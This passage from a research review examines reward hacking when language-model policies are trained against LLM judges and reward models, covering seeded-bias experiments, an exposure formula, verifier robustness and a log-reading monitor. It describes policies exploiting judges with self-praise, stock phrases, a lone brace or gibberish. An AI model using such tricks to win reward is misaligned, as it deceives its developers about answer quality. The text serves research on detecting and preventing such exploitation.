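| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Warm closing remarks | Instructions | – | None |
| A rigid layout | Medical | – | None |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers contain self-praise (odds of 0.25) and 30 of 100 poor ones do (odds of 0.43). The odds ratio is then 0.58. Policies generally found a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher, probably because ordinary training on the rubric already makes such features more common, and the bonus then increases them further.

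Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and a follow-up experiment weakens it. The researchers repeated the stock-phrase and three-part-layout runs with a bonus of 0.3 and then 1.0. Both times, the policy found the stock phrase much sooner, even though it had the lower odds ratio.

The odds ratio also does not account for how often the policy writes the feature, but exposure does. The researchers suspect that hacking did not occur in two settings because the features were rare in those tasks.

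When the bonus was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, the policy started using the stock phrase at step 70 instead of step 133, and the layout at step 262 instead of step 316. But the layout then spread at the same slow pace whatever the bonus, probably because it was hard for the model to write. When told to use the layout, Qwen3 4B managed it only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

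Self-praise was the bias that took longest to appear and did the most harm. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the rubric score alone, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Self-praise also caused the largest loss on instruction following. These results come from single runs, but a developer who relied on a 300-step trial would have stopped before self-praise appeared on either task.

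### Biases that nobody has listed

To calculate exposure, a developer needs a list of patterns to count. The CHERRL results give some idea of how a bias missing from that list might behave.

A run without hacking doesn't show that the scorer is unbiased. The bonus for warm closing remarks changed the medical policy within 68 steps but had no visible effect on the instruction-following policy. A developer who tested a scorer only on instruction following could have declared it safe and then used it for medical advice.

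A bias toward a feature that often accompanies good answers is also harder to notice, because the feature and answer quality may increase together at first. A reader would have little reason to object to a friendly closing line until nearly every answer had one.

Direct scoring may make this worse when the judge and the policy come from the same pretrained model. If the judge favours familiar text, both rates in the exposure formula rise together. Lyu and colleagues mention that the rates can move together when a judge accepts a format the policy already favours. Their experiments can't show how often this happens, because they set the doses independently of the judges' flaws.

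Researchers can search training logs for biases without naming them first. CHERRL describes an agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but never sees the bonus separately. It compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what has changed and then narrows down when the change began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six hacked runs, and 82 steps late in the other. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six.

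This precaution is cheap, at about five cents per run, but the test was fairly easy. All six runs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The added biases also left recognisable wording or structure in the answers. Such an agent would have much less to find in the plausible wrong solutions that fooled judges of school mathematics.

### A verifier that became more accurate and easier to exploit

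In the closest comparison of a trained scorer with its own untrained base, the trained scorer had higher false-positive rates, although training could in principle lower them and so reduce exposure.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to decide whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one. They had the model judge each answer several times, then trained it on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match, the trained model recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49 per cent before training, and the answers it accepted were more often correct.

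They then used each version in reinforcement learning, with a Qwen2.5 policy of 7 billion parameters. A rule-based checker graded every answer, and the model rechecked those that the rules rejected. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3 with the untrained version, 55.6 with the fine-tuned version and 55.0 with the rules alone. In the fine-tuned version's run, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had started to submit a single brace or long stretches of gibberish, although nobody had seeded either.

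On general science questions, the policy trained with the fine-tuned version scored at most 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

Lyu and colleagues later measured both versions. The fine-tuned one accepted the brace on 63 per cent of problems and its base on 13 per cent. If a policy writes the brace in 4 per cent of its answers, the exposures at 256 answers per step are

256 × 0.04 × 0.63 = 6.5

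256 × 0.04 × 0.13 = 1.3

In the main runs, policies did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. With the base model, the brace would also have done worse than an ordinary attempt on hard problems, so GRPO would have made it rarer on average.

The table shows the four judges that Lyu and colleagues tested most fully. Accuracy is the average of a judge's success rates on the policy's right and wrong answers.

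| Judge | Trained to check answers | Accuracy (%) | Hard-problem runs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | Yes | 98.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek 1.5B | Yes | 97.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | No | 96.7 | 3 of 3 |
| Original DeepSeek 1.5B | No | 93.3 | 1 of 3 |

Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference between the two DeepSeek versions, because their prompts also differed. The fine-tuned version received the problem and worked through a list of steps, while the original received only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, hiding the question had made a larger judge much harder to fool, so the prompt could explain much of the gap. Testing both versions with the same prompt would separate the two causes.

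The fine-tuning data also consisted of verdicts on whether answers were correct. Human preference labels might have a different effect.

### Trained scorers that held up

xVerify, which other researchers had also fine-tuned to check answers, points the other way. The small version in the table accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4 per cent of problems. When Huang and colleagues used a version with 3 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the policy was still at its best after 550 steps. The judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained on cut-off answers also resisted empty responses, though only in tests without a policy.

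Huang and colleagues think xVerify is robust because it gives its verdict immediately. A phrase such as "I know the answer is correct" can mislead a judge that reasons in writing first. This may hold only when judges check answers against a key. On open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues found less severe hacking with reasoning judges than with judges that graded immediately, even among the smallest judges.

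Untrained judges vary just as much. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 with the same prompt. Qwen3.6 35B accepted the brace on 85 per cent of problems but "Thought process:" on only 3 per cent. Qwen3.8 27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5 per cent of problems. Knowing whether a judge was trained for the job is therefore a poor substitute for testing it. Testing 14 patterns on 471 problems takes about 6,600 queries, far fewer than a training run needs.

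### The same human labels in two kinds of reward model

All of these verifiers had a correct answer to compare with. For open-ended tasks, *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scalar and generative reward models trained on the same 40,500 human preference labels. The generative models named the better of two answers. Both kinds started from the same Llama models, but the generative ones also learned from the raters' written comments.

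The researchers trained a Llama policy with each scorer and measured how often GPT-5 preferred each policy's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user requests.

| Source of the reward | 3B reward model (%) | 8B reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative, probability of winning | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Generative, wins against the policy's other answers | 36.4 | 38.7 |
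| Generative, wins against fixed answers | 35.8 | 39.4 |

Switching from a scalar to a generative reward model gained 0.9 to 2.6 points. Changing the method for converting the generative model's verdicts into rewards gained another 2.9 to 5.0 points, with the same labels and base model.

The usual method compares each answer with one reference answer and uses the model's probability that the new answer is better as the reward. But once the model has written its reasoning, that probability is close to 0 or 1, so a narrow win and a clear win earn almost the same reward. In a related model that graded single answers, 88 per cent of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the ranking method, the model compares eight answers with one another and each win adds 0.1 to an answer's reward, which can therefore take eight values from 0 to 0.7.

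Ranking gives the policy more to learn from, but it doesn't remove bias. If the model slightly favours lists, a list that it ranks above an equally good paragraph still gets credit for a full win.

The study can't show whether human labels make a scorer harder to exploit, because every scorer in it had learned from them. It would probably also miss overoptimisation, because Wang and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps and kept the version that GPT-4o rated best. Any decline after that point would not appear in the results.

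### The same base model with and without training

Raychev and colleagues come closer to a direct test on an open-ended task, story writing. In one part of their study, they used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to train a policy of the same size. The judge was either the original model or a version trained on their gold judge's verdicts. They trained the policy with an online form of DPO, in which the judge repeatedly chooses between two new stories from the current policy.

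When the judge answered immediately, the trained version was better throughout. The policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the higher-rated policy would win about 94 per cent of comparisons.

When the judge reasoned before scoring, whether training it helped depended on when policy training stopped. The policy trained with the trained judge peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the untrained judge had reached 542. A developer without a gold score would have had trouble telling when to stop.

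The comparison favours the trained judge, because the gold judge supplied both the trained judge's labels and the final ratings. If the Reddit voters whose choices shaped the gold judge like a certain kind of twist ending, training a policy against a judge that learned to reward such endings would appear to produce better stories. The experiment therefore shows that training brings a scorer closer to the source of its labels, but it can't show whether that source is biased.

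Lee and colleagues compared direct scoring with a trained reward model, and Ye and Benton compared a trained Qwen3 model with one that was only prompted. Both studies also come close, but their labels came from language models.

None of these experiments compares a policy trained at length against a scorer fitted to human labels with one trained at length against the same base model prompted to score directly. The hard part would be choosing who rates the final answers. If the people who supplied the labels also rated the policies, any taste they shared would count as quality and favour the trained scorer. If a language model rated them, its preferences might overlap with those of the prompted scorer. A fairer test would use raters from a different group than the labellers, without telling them which scorer was involved. Training would also have to run for well over 500 steps, since self-praise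 took more than 450 to appear in CHERRL.
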